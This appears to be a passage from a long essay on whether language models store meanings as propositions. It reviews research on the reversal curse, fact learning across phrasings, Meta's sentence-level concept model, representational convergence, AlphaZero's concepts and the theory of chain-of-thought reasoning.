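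Both copies could complete the new statements almost perfectly. But when the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first copy never answered correctly, while the second did so 97.7% of the time. Training the first copy for four times as long on the new facts made no difference. The second copy's earlier practice helped even when its content was wrong or on another topic: accuracy was 63.9% when all the capitals in the practice were wrong, and 90.0% when the practice facts were about currencies. The second copy had learned how to respond to a kind of request, and could apply this to facts it was trained on later.

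Jang and colleagues then replaced the first copy's vector just before the answer with the one that the statement form produces, and accuracy rose from zero to 96.3%. The new vector may have contained the answer, but adding one fixed direction to the original vector, the same for every country, worked almost as well, even when the researchers derived that direction from facts about birth years. So the first copy had stored the capitals, but the wording of the request prevented it from retrieving them.

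The practice didn't carry over to every phrasing. The prompt "- Capital of X:" is nearly the same as one of the five practised forms, but "X's capital is" resembles none of them, and the second copy scored only 16.5% on it. *User as Engram* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a test of four facts. When a fact was written into a model for one phrasing, the model could answer half of the reworded questions, mainly those that ended in the same words. Writing the fact in for all five phrasings let the model answer every reworded question, but took five times as much computation.

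The wording used in training also affects how long a model retains facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion parameters twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the twentieth fact, the model could answer 1% of questions about the first nineteen if each fact had been taught by repeating the same statement, and 46% if each had been taught with 24 varied examples.

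In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues found that teaching a model later facts with varied examples raised its accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while the way the model had learned the earlier fact made no clear difference. Repeating one sentence may damage the model's ability to answer questions more than it damages the stored facts. In 54 cases, a model trained by repetition failed every question about a fact, yet it typically kept 69% of the boost that training had given to the log-probability of the original statement.

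### The reversal curse

The best-known evidence that models don't store propositions comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with thirty paraphrases of each. When the facts put the description first, as in this example, the model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description only 0.1% of the time when given the name. When the facts put the name first, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. The paraphrases didn't help because they all kept the original order.

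Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given one of those parents, it could name the child only 33% of the time. The model could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt.

A model that doesn't reverse a sentence hasn't always failed, since "Anna is a doctor" doesn't tell anyone who "a doctor" is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test has to use the appropriate inverse relation, as "child of" is the inverse of "parent of". Someone who thinks that propositions have parts could add that two different relations make two different propositions. But this doesn't excuse a failure to reverse the sentence about the composer of "Abyssal Melodies", because the parts are the same in both directions. People also find some things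 harder to recall backwards, such as the alphabet, but someone who has just learned who composed a piece can normally say what that person composed.

Much of the reversal curse comes from reading text left to right. A model that learns to predict a name from a description gets no practice at predicting the description from the name. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text both forwards and backwards, without reversing the words within names. This greatly reduced the problem but used every word twice. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also attributes the curse to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse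 relations, and reports that training on both orders largely removes it.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, offer a deeper explanation. A model's early layers form one vector for Tom Smith when his name appears in the input, and its late layers form another when the model is about to output his name. Nothing in the design links the two vectors, so what the model learns for one needn't affect the other. People with similar names also have overlapping vectors, so learning something about one person disturbs what the model has learned about the others.

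To test this, Wang and Sun replaced every name with its own single vector. An ordinary transformer trained on some facts in both directions could then reverse other facts it had seen in only one. It scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means it always ranked the right answer first. The same kind of model failed when it was given names instead. This is about the best evidence for Good's idea that a standard item for each thing would reduce the training data needed. But Wang and Sun had to supply the standard items themselves, which Good thought would be the hard part.

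A model that overcomes the reversal curse may still not store a fact as a single record. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model fill them in. In tests on invented celebrities, these methods raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 45% in one model and 86.4% in another. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name that the model later had to produce.

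Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two were far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't reliably tell whether the step from one state to another led to the fact's reverse or to some other fact. The models seem to have stored the fact and its reverse as two entries. These tests would detect only a linear link, so the two could still be linked in a more complicated way. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that adding the right training data is enough for even a one-layer transformer to overcome the reversal curse, but better answers don't show how many entries a model has.

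Another remedy is to retrieve the original text instead of changing the weights. *Latent learning* (2025) found that a system which always retrieved the right past examples could use what it had learned more flexibly. This fits a pattern that *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws from earlier research, in which models reason substantially better from facts in the prompt than from facts they learned by fine-tuning. Such a system keeps the exact wording and works out the meaning each time it uses the text, unlike Sachs's listeners, who remembered the meaning but soon forgot the wording. Retrieval requires storage and computation but avoids further training.

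Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, or old ones such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. The results are good evidence of what this kind of training does, but not of how often the largest current models fail.

### Predicting the next meaning

In December 2024 Loïc Barrault and colleagues at Meta described a model that comes closer to Good's design. Their Large Concept Model predicts the meaning of the next sentence instead of the next token. (By a "concept" they mean, roughly, a whole sentence.)

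According to *The Future of AI* (2025), the model has three parts. An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, the core predicts the next vector from the previous ones, and a decoder turns that vector back into words. The encoder, SONAR, handles over 200 written languages and 76 spoken ones, so a model can read in one language and answer in another. *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024) explains that SONAR averages the vectors for a text's tokens into one vector of 1,024 numbers. Its training penalises distance between the vectors for a sentence and its translation, so SONAR learns to give them similar vectors. Wu and colleagues found the same similarity in models that nobody had trained to produce it.

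A model that predicts meanings can average alternatives that should stay separate, a problem that token prediction avoids. Suppose that "The bridge was closed" could lead to "Anna took the ferry" or "Anna went home". A token model can give each continuation a probability of a half. A model that outputs one vector and is trained to minimise its average error will aim between the two, at a point that may not correspond to any sensible sentence. Good's probabilistic regeneration avoids this by keeping both possibilities open. Meta's researchers got better results from diffusion, in which the model starts from random numbers and refines them in steps towards one definite sentence.

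Their largest version had seven billion parameters. They tested it on writing and expanding summaries, and reported that it generalized to languages it hadn't trained on and outperformed other models of its size. These tasks require little step-by-step reasoning, so they don't show whether the core can draw conclusions from one sentence vector to the next.

The design saves computation, because the core takes one step for a sentence of 20 tokens where an ordinary model takes 20. But the sentence takes more space to store as a SONAR vector than as text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so the text takes about 340. The vector, at 16 bits a number, takes 16,384 bits, or about 48 times as much. The memory comparison is more favorable to this design while the model is running, because an ordinary model has to keep keys and values for every token.

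*SONAR-LLM* (2025) describes a successor that still predicts sentence vectors but learns from how well those vectors decode into the right tokens. Its developers tested it only in English and claim better efficiency on long texts but no fundamentally new abilities. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) presents a newer set of sentence vectors for text and speech.

### Whether text alone can supply meaning

Some philosophers and linguists would object to calling any of these vectors a meaning. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rulebook for answering Chinese questions by the shapes of the characters. His answers could convince the people outside that he knew Chinese, but he wouldn't understand a word. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules isn't enough for understanding. In 1990 Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first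 language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more meaningless symbols unless the learner can connect some of them to things in the world.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this to language models in 2020. They imagined two people on separate islands who write to each other through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus, which has never encountered a bear or a stick, cannot help.

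Language models now give sensible answers to questions like this, so the octopus story is a poor guide to what they can do. Bender and Koller argued that no amount of text would be enough to learn meaning, so they would undercut their own argument if they replied that the models have read a great deal about bears and sticks while the octopus had only two people's messages. They could still hold that the model's advice, though good, isn't *about* bears.

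Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a model could learn these relations from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended a different route to meaning, through the history of a word's use. Someone who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him by name, because their use of the name traces back through other speakers to him. Language models also got their words from people. Whether this is enough for a model's words to refer to things depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community that uses those words, or is more like a parrot that has picked them up.

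The objection that models learn only from text also applies less and less, because many now learn from images too. Wu and colleagues found that such models give an image and its caption similar vectors. When they replaced the vectors for a patch of one colour with a vector based on the word for a different colour, they could make the model report the second colour. Harnad would have to count this as some connection to the world, but Searle would say that a computer receives pictures as more symbols.

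Good's storage argument survives either way. It requires statements with the same meaning to lead to the same state, whatever that state is about.

### What would justify crediting a model with a proposition

Even if a model's states mean something, researchers still have to establish which propositions the model holds. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would record all of an AI system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes over time. He assesses probes, feature dictionaries and written chains of thought as ways to do this. He also considers theories from psychosemantics, the philosophical study of what gives a mental state its content.

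Suppose a log contains the entry "The model believes that Anya works at Meta." A log based on output would include this entry for the model that saw one biography, because that model can correctly complete the sentence about her job. But it can't retrieve the fact from her name or answer a question about it. A more accurate entry would be that the model predicts "Meta" as the continuation of a certain text, because what it has learned is a wording.

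It also matters whether a model can draw conclusions from the facts it states. O'Neill and colleagues asked whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A model might reply that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C but never conclude that the vessel would melt. They therefore marked the answers in two ways, a strict one that required the conclusion and a generous one that gave credit just for stating the fact. Models trained by repetition scored 26 to 28 points higher under the generous marking, while models trained on varied examples scored only 3 or 4 points higher. On any theory that ties belief to inference, the models trained on varied examples are better candidates for believing that Zorvathine melts in the cold.

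The first copy in Jang and colleagues' experiment is harder to classify. It had stored the capital of X, which could be retrieved with one change to a vector, but it couldn't answer "- Capital of X:" unaided. Similarly, a woman who can't think of a name until someone tells her the first letter did, in a sense, already know it. A log would need to record what it takes to retrieve a belief as well as its content.

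No current method could produce such a log on its own. A probe tests only for what researchers specify in advance, so it can confirm that a particular proposition is present but won't discover unexpected ones. A feature dictionary can turn up unexpected concepts, but, as with *kill* and *humans*, it doesn't show which proposition they form. Researchers can test a proposed entry by changing it and checking whether the model's conclusions change to match. The Dallas experiment did this, and it remains some of the better evidence that a model represents a proposition, in this case that Dallas is in Texas. It doesn't show whether the model believes that proposition or has only learned what people write.

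### How much of Good's economy the evidence shows

Nobody has measured how much storage a language model saves by sharing facts between wordings. The biography probes and Jang's intervention suggest that one record can serve several wordings, while the work on reversal suggests that recalling a fact in the reverse direction requires a second record. Two records per fact would be far fewer than a hundred, but this doesn't establish Good's factor of 10,000, which concerned the associations between facts.

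The need to save storage may also be a weaker pressure than Good thought. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the biography project, estimates that models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A fact that picks one answer out of a thousand takes about ten bits, or five parameters. At that rate, the ten million statements Good thought a person could learn would fit into 50 million parameters. Storing each statement in a hundred separate wordings would take five billion, about 0.3% of V4-Pro's parameters.

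The evidence for a saving in training data is stronger. A model that had to learn each of a million facts in five forms would need five million examples. If it were first trained on all five forms of a thousand facts, as in Jang's experiment, it could learn the rest from one form each, for a total of about a million examples. The extra forms then add to the number of examples instead of multiplying it, which is how propositions saved links in Good's calculation. But the saving applies only to requests that resemble those in the training data, and a model trained only on statements doesn't get it.

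## Whether a machine's concepts would fit human words

Good assumed that an ultraintelligent machine would work with meanings that people could express in sentences. Language models learn from human text, so it isn't surprising that their internal states often match human words. A more advanced machine, or one that learned from something other than text, might use concepts that no human sentence expresses. Its internal states could still have parts and be true or false, but people couldn't put their meaning into words.

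### Minsky's argument about aliens

Minsky (1985) made an early argument against this possibility in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*. He predicted that people would be able to talk to any aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways.

Minsky started from what he called economics. Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, and he argued that managing them takes symbols for objects, causes and goals. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features, so a mind that took in each scene as an undivided whole would never see the same thing twice and couldn't learn from experience. If it picks out a cup as a separate object, it can use what it knows about cups in any kitchen, so it needs less training data. It also needs less machinery, because it can reuse the same processes on each part of a problem in turn.

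Minsky thought that grammar reflects this way of thinking, with nouns for objects and verbs for changes. English can also put one clause inside another, as in "Ben thinks that Anna sold the car". He argued that minds do the same with thoughts, using a finished thought as a single object within the next one. The machinery that handles thoughts about cars can then handle thoughts about thoughts. Minsky believed that aliens who couldn't do this might have excellent fixed skills but would lack general intelligence. Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity argument also depends on reusable parts.

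An alien could do all of this and still pick out different objects than people do. Minsky's answer was the sparseness principle, which holds that some ideas are so much simpler than anything else with similar uses that every evolving mind will come across them first.

Minsky's evidence came from Turing machines, which are minimal computers that read and write symbols by following a short list of rules. He and his student Daniel Bobrow worked through the few thousand simplest ones. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols one longer. Minsky saw this as the beginning of counting. He expected any rival to counting to appear only among far more complicated machines, so he thought a mind would find counting many times before it found the rival.

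Arithmetic is also very hard to change slightly. If the aliens treated 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 would equal 0 and 4 + 5 would equal 3, so a herder who added five sheep to four would calculate a total of three. If they left out the number 4, they would have to adjust all the other numbers, and would only have renamed them.

The search is weaker evidence than the example of the sheep because Minsky ranked processes by how many rules a Turing machine needs for them, and another kind of elementary computer might put other processes first. Two minds can agree about arithmetic without doing it the same way. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model and a person can still communicate about the sum if they mean the same thing by "95".

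Minsky called his arguments very weak and conceded that they might apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and controlling the physical world. Beyond those stages, he hoped people could at least discuss how much space and time the aliens were using. He also expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can have all kinds of variations. These are serious concessions when his arguments are applied to Good's prediction, because an ultraintelligent machine would be well past the early stages and would presumably spend much of its time on complicated things.

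### Whether separately trained models agree

Minsky had no alien minds to examine, but researchers can now compare neural networks that learned from different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that such networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

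Huh and colleagues compared two models by which things each treats as similar. They did not compare the models' vectors number by number, because the fifth number in one has nothing to do with the fifth number in the other. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model. If three of those images are paired with three of those captions, the score is 0.3. The final score is the average over all 1,024 pairs, and unrelated models would get about 0.01.

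Huh and colleagues found that language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly. But the agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16, which means that a pair of models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. They left open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with a lot left to explain.

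"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks' representations might converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The last reason is close to Minsky's sparseness principle.

They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Some training methods teach a model which things occur together. In the ideal case, the similarity the model assigns to *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

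log [ P(*a* and *b* together) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)) ]

Suppose gulls appear in 1% of scenes, ferries in 2%, and both in 0.5%. They occur together 25 times as often as they would by chance, so the similarity is log 25. A model trained on photographs and a model trained on descriptions would both arrive at this number if every photograph and description captured everything about its scene. But real photographs and descriptions leave things out. Huh and colleagues point out that an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that language may not capture what it is like to watch a total eclipse.

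The argument works best for something like colour. In language models, the distances between colour words resemble the differences people see between the colours. Huh and colleagues got roughly the same arrangement from which colours occur near each other in photographs.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that the original test measures only coarse agreement. In a collection of 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car just because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car at any angle. With one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 on the original collection to 0.008 when neighbours could come from any of 15 million items. Models that worked with the same kind of data kept agreeing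 with each other as the collection grew. Stronger language models and richer captions didn't close the gap between vision and language.

This test is strict, because two people who agree about what a car is might choose completely different sets of ten pictures from a collection of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable. They conclude that image and text models agree on broad categories but arrange the details within each category differently.

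Another criticism is that larger models can score higher on some measures of similarity even when their representations are unrelated. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the data to see what score unrelated representations would get. According to a summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend towards greater overall similarity largely disappeared after the correction, but larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the overall trend because it works on the highest score among many layers. They consider overall convergence an open question.

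Some of the similarity also comes from models having the same design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and only 0.612 between trained ones. Gröger and colleagues found that this measure, among others, can be inflated. The trained models were more alike in how they processed their input than in how they got from there to an answer.

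*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations, since models could have learned the same spurious correlation.

Ordinary words are coarse, so coarse agreement may be enough for them. "Car", for example, applies to any make of car, seen from any angle. The results therefore give some reason to expect a machine to have states corresponding to many common nouns, and less reason to expect this for finer distinctions. But people took the photographs, wrote the captions and designed the models, often to imitate human abilities. A better test would use a machine that learned without human examples.

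### What AlphaZero could teach grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It had no language and never saw a human game. Yet McGrath and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Minsky would have expected this, since people and AlphaZero were searching for good moves in the same small domain.

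Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with ones it considered worse. They assumed that some concept explained the preference and that a vector *v* could represent it. If *z*⁺ is the network's state at one step of the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ is its state at the same step of a worse one, they required

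*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step. In other words, the concept had to be at least as present in the continuation that AlphaZero liked. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) Among the vectors that met these conditions, they looked for one with few non-zero entries, so that it would contain as little irrelevant information as possible.

Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas or fitted only one position. To find more advanced concepts, the researchers used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed. To test whether each concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability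 removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The researchers measured novelty by running 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced states that varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for the human games. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a closer match than the human ones for every number of directions used. This removed a further 27.1% of the concepts.

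A concept can pass this test without being new to people, because the test compares the positions people reach, as AlphaZero's network represents them, rather than what people know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but rarely get to use it because opponents avoid it.

The last stage involved four of the world's best players: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

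| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king just enough for White to give up the queen later and still come out ahead. Before studying this concept, the player solved none of its four puzzles, and afterwards solved two of four.

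Schut and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept because there were so few players and puzzles. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have learned to look for strange moves. The grandmasters had no comparison group, unlike the program that served as a student. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a player who found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about playing for space while a pawn behind, but missed its move in a later puzzle for the same concept.

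### When a concept has no word

The study suggests that people can grasp a concept they have no word for. People could describe what the bishop move achieved, but it was much harder to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues tried to describe some of the concepts and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete. They also noted that any description has to use existing words, so it will make a new concept sound like an old one.

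In *Some Relations between Semantically Coupled Languages and Machines*, Davies (1986) formally describes how a machine's language can fail to express differences between its states. He imagines a machine with two switches, whose four combinations stand for the four suits of cards. If its language has only the words "red" and "black", the machine can truthfully report "black" when it is in the club state, but it can't express the difference between a club and a spade unless the word "club" is added.

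Larger machines can make far more distinctions than any language has words. A machine with *n* switches has 2ⁿ states. Those states form 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 non-empty sets, and the machine's behaviour could depend on whether its current state is in any one of them. With only 20 switches, specifying a typical set would take about a million bits, or some 60,000 tokens of text. English could describe the set in principle, by listing its states with "or" between them, but the description would be too long for anyone to use.

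A real machine also has limited storage, so it couldn't keep a separate rule for most of these sets. The important cases are concepts that the machine can encode briefly but that take many words to express in English. For example, a complicated relation among chess pieces might be represented by a single direction in AlphaZero's network but take a page to describe.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for such cases. They accept that a long description may exist for any concept, but a short word is easier to use and can combine with other words. Chess players, for example, call an attack by one piece on two others a "fork", so they can talk about setting one up or avoiding one without explaining it each time. This shortens communication and probably reduces the load on working memory, much as number words do.

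Hewitt and colleagues add a word to a language model by giving it a new token and training only that token's vector. They made words for the length and variety of answers, and one for what a model itself treats as a good answer. They expect the need for new words to grow as machines surpass people, and reject the view that larger models will automatically end up with human concepts.

People may also be able to explain more with the words they already have. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models to explain a chess engine's moves. The models mostly described obvious features of the board instead of ideas that would apply to other positions. The researchers then had the models look for properties that appeared after one move and not after another, which is similar to how Schut and colleagues found their vectors. This nearly tripled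 the average score for finding ideas that carried over to new positions, without any further training.

In *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, Bennett (2021) argues more pessimistically that people might be unable to follow a superintelligent machine's reasons. He expects such a machine to use highly compressed representations because they generalize better, but the more efficiently a signal is compressed, the more it looks like random noise to anyone without the decoder. He adds that a machine with different needs and senses might not find the same things meaningful as people do.

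Compression alone doesn't show that the concepts are alien. A compressed file of an English novel looks like noise, but everything in it can be said in English. Bennett's point about different needs is stronger, because a machine with different needs would have a reason to draw different distinctions. AlphaZero was trained only to win, not to finish quickly or avoid positions that tire people out. Schut and colleagues think this helps explain why some of its plans seem unnatural to grandmasters.

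### LeCun's objection

The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects to putting language at the centre of intelligence. In 2022 he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that most human and animal knowledge is non-linguistic, and that a system trained only on language would never come close to human intelligence. LeCun thinks a machine needs a world model that predicts how the world will change and what effects the machine's own actions would have, like the one a cat uses to plan a jump without language.

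LeCun often compares the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at two million bytes a second through the optic nerves, has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. The training text is roughly the same size, and nobody could read it in a thousand lifetimes. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the comparison exaggerates how much there is to learn from it. LeCun replies that a learner needs repetition to discover regularities.

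He also thinks a world model shouldn't predict every detail. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move, so his designs predict a vector that summarizes the next scene and leaves out such details. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta published V-JEPA 2, which learned this way from over a million hours of video. They then trained a version on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements.

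To move a cup, the system starts with a picture of the goal. It imagines many sequences of movements, predicts the vector that each would lead to, and picks the sequence whose predicted vector is closest to the vector for the goal. The arm makes the first movement, and the process starts again. The system picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in about 65% to 80% of attempts in laboratories it hadn't trained in. No part of its planning uses sentences. But success at these short tasks doesn't show that a world model can plan a journey or prove a theorem.

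Language-trained models have done better than LeCun expected. In a 2022 interview he said that even a vastly larger language model would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. About a year later, models trained on text could correctly answer whether the object would move. Koepke and colleagues note that researchers have also used text-only models for visual reasoning and robotics. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models wrote code that drew pictures good enough to train a decent vision model.

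LeCun could answer that describing what happens to a table is much easier than controlling a hand. He may be right, but Good's prediction doesn't require a machine to do everything with propositions. People can't put into words exactly how they balance on a bicycle, but they still use propositions to decide where to ride it.

A world model may also have states that match propositions. V-JEPA 2 learned from video without any text. Its developers then connected it to a language model and trained the two together, and the combined system did well at answering questions about videos. So at least some of what V-JEPA 2 had learned from video could be put into words. It is less clear how much different world models have in common. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), convergence between models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

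## Reasoning written out in words

A language model does its longest reasoning in text, whatever concepts it has. A current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a hard question. This is the best evidence so far for the fourth claim, that a machine would think in words. But even if a model needs to write out its reasoning, it might not need to do so in English.

### Why writing helps

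Suppose there are five cups, with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. It could write down the ball's position after each swap:

| Cups swapped | Ball is now under |
|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 |

To write each number, the model needs only the previous number and the next swap, so a shuffle of a thousand swaps takes longer, but no single step is harder.

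A model that answers straight away has to fit all of this into one pass through its layers. Each layer of a transformer works from the results of the layer below, so a result from layer 40 can affect layer 41 but never layer 10, even while the model is processing later tokens. V4-Pro has 61 layers, so a single pass allows at most 61 layers of calculation in a row. Writing a token sends a result back to the start, because the new token enters at the first layer. With a hundred tokens of working, a calculation can go through 6,100 layers. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they copied a vector from a late layer into an early one to correct a model's answer to a two-hop question.

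Instead of following the ball one swap at a time, the model could combine the first swap with the second and the third with the fourth, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. The ball's position before the third swap wouldn't be available yet, so the model would have to work out where every cup went. Eight swaps take three rounds of combining, and a thousand take about ten. A model with 61 layers could in principle handle a very long shuffle this way, but longer shuffles need more rounds, and the number of layers is fixed. Shortcuts that need only a fixed number of rounds exist for three or four cups, but nobody has found one for five, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

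Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this kind of task, with arbitrary rearrangements of five objects. The models did well when they wrote out the steps, but without written steps they were right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing a number from one to five.

The written steps might have helped only by giving the models more to learn from in training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the running result at every point in the input, without letting them read their predictions back. These models had the same extra information in training but still couldn't do the task well.

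### What the theorems prove

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power a transformer gains from writing different numbers of intermediate steps before it answers. In the table, *n* is the input length.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of logic gates with a fixed number of layers can solve |
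| About log *n* | Slightly more at best |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, which includes following the ball |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of *n* |

A finite-state machine reads its input once and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Five states are enough for the cups. For the last two rows, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that performs one step of a Turing machine for every token it writes. They note that running a large model for that many steps would often be impractical.

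The results require the transformer's numbers to become slightly more precise as the text gets longer. In the constructions, attention averages equally over the best-matching tokens and ignores the current one, and normalization is slightly more flexible than usual. The conclusion that a transformer can't follow the ball without writing also depends on an unproven conjecture about circuits, which most experts accept.

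Li and colleagues instead assumed numbers of fixed precision, with rounding after every operation, which is closer to how real hardware works. Such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of digits has an odd or even number of ones without written steps. With *T* written steps, it can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can. The proof gives each gate its own token. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs from earlier in the text, and the feed-forward network works out the gate's output, which is written as the next token. The theorem allows a different transformer for each input length, which makes it easier to prove but less realistic.

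According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of the theory, essentially all known results place transformers that don't write out intermediate steps within the same fixed-depth limits. A transformer that can write an unlimited number of steps can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The limits also apply only as inputs grow without bound, so they don't determine whether a particular model can answer a particular question in one pass. The proofs don't require natural language. In Li's proof, the chain of thought is a string of ones and zeros. The theory therefore explains why writing out steps would help a transformer, but not why those steps would be in English.

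### Whether the model uses what it writes

A model could write out its reasoning and then ignore it when answering. To test for this, researchers can let a model finish its chain of thought, replace the text with something else and make the model answer immediately.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, did this with a relative of the cup problem, in which the model has to work out which of 60 possible orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. Small transformers that wrote the orientation after each rotation were always right, even with 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the writing with filler, accuracy fell to about one in 60, the rate for guessing. Models that never wrote anything could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. He and colleagues also prove that no amount of training can get a transformer past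 the limit of a single pass once its chain is removed.

Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model, was also given the rotation problem in words. With four rotations, it got 62% right when it wrote out its working and at most 3% when filler replaced the working. With eight rotations, it got only 29% right even when it wrote out its working in full.

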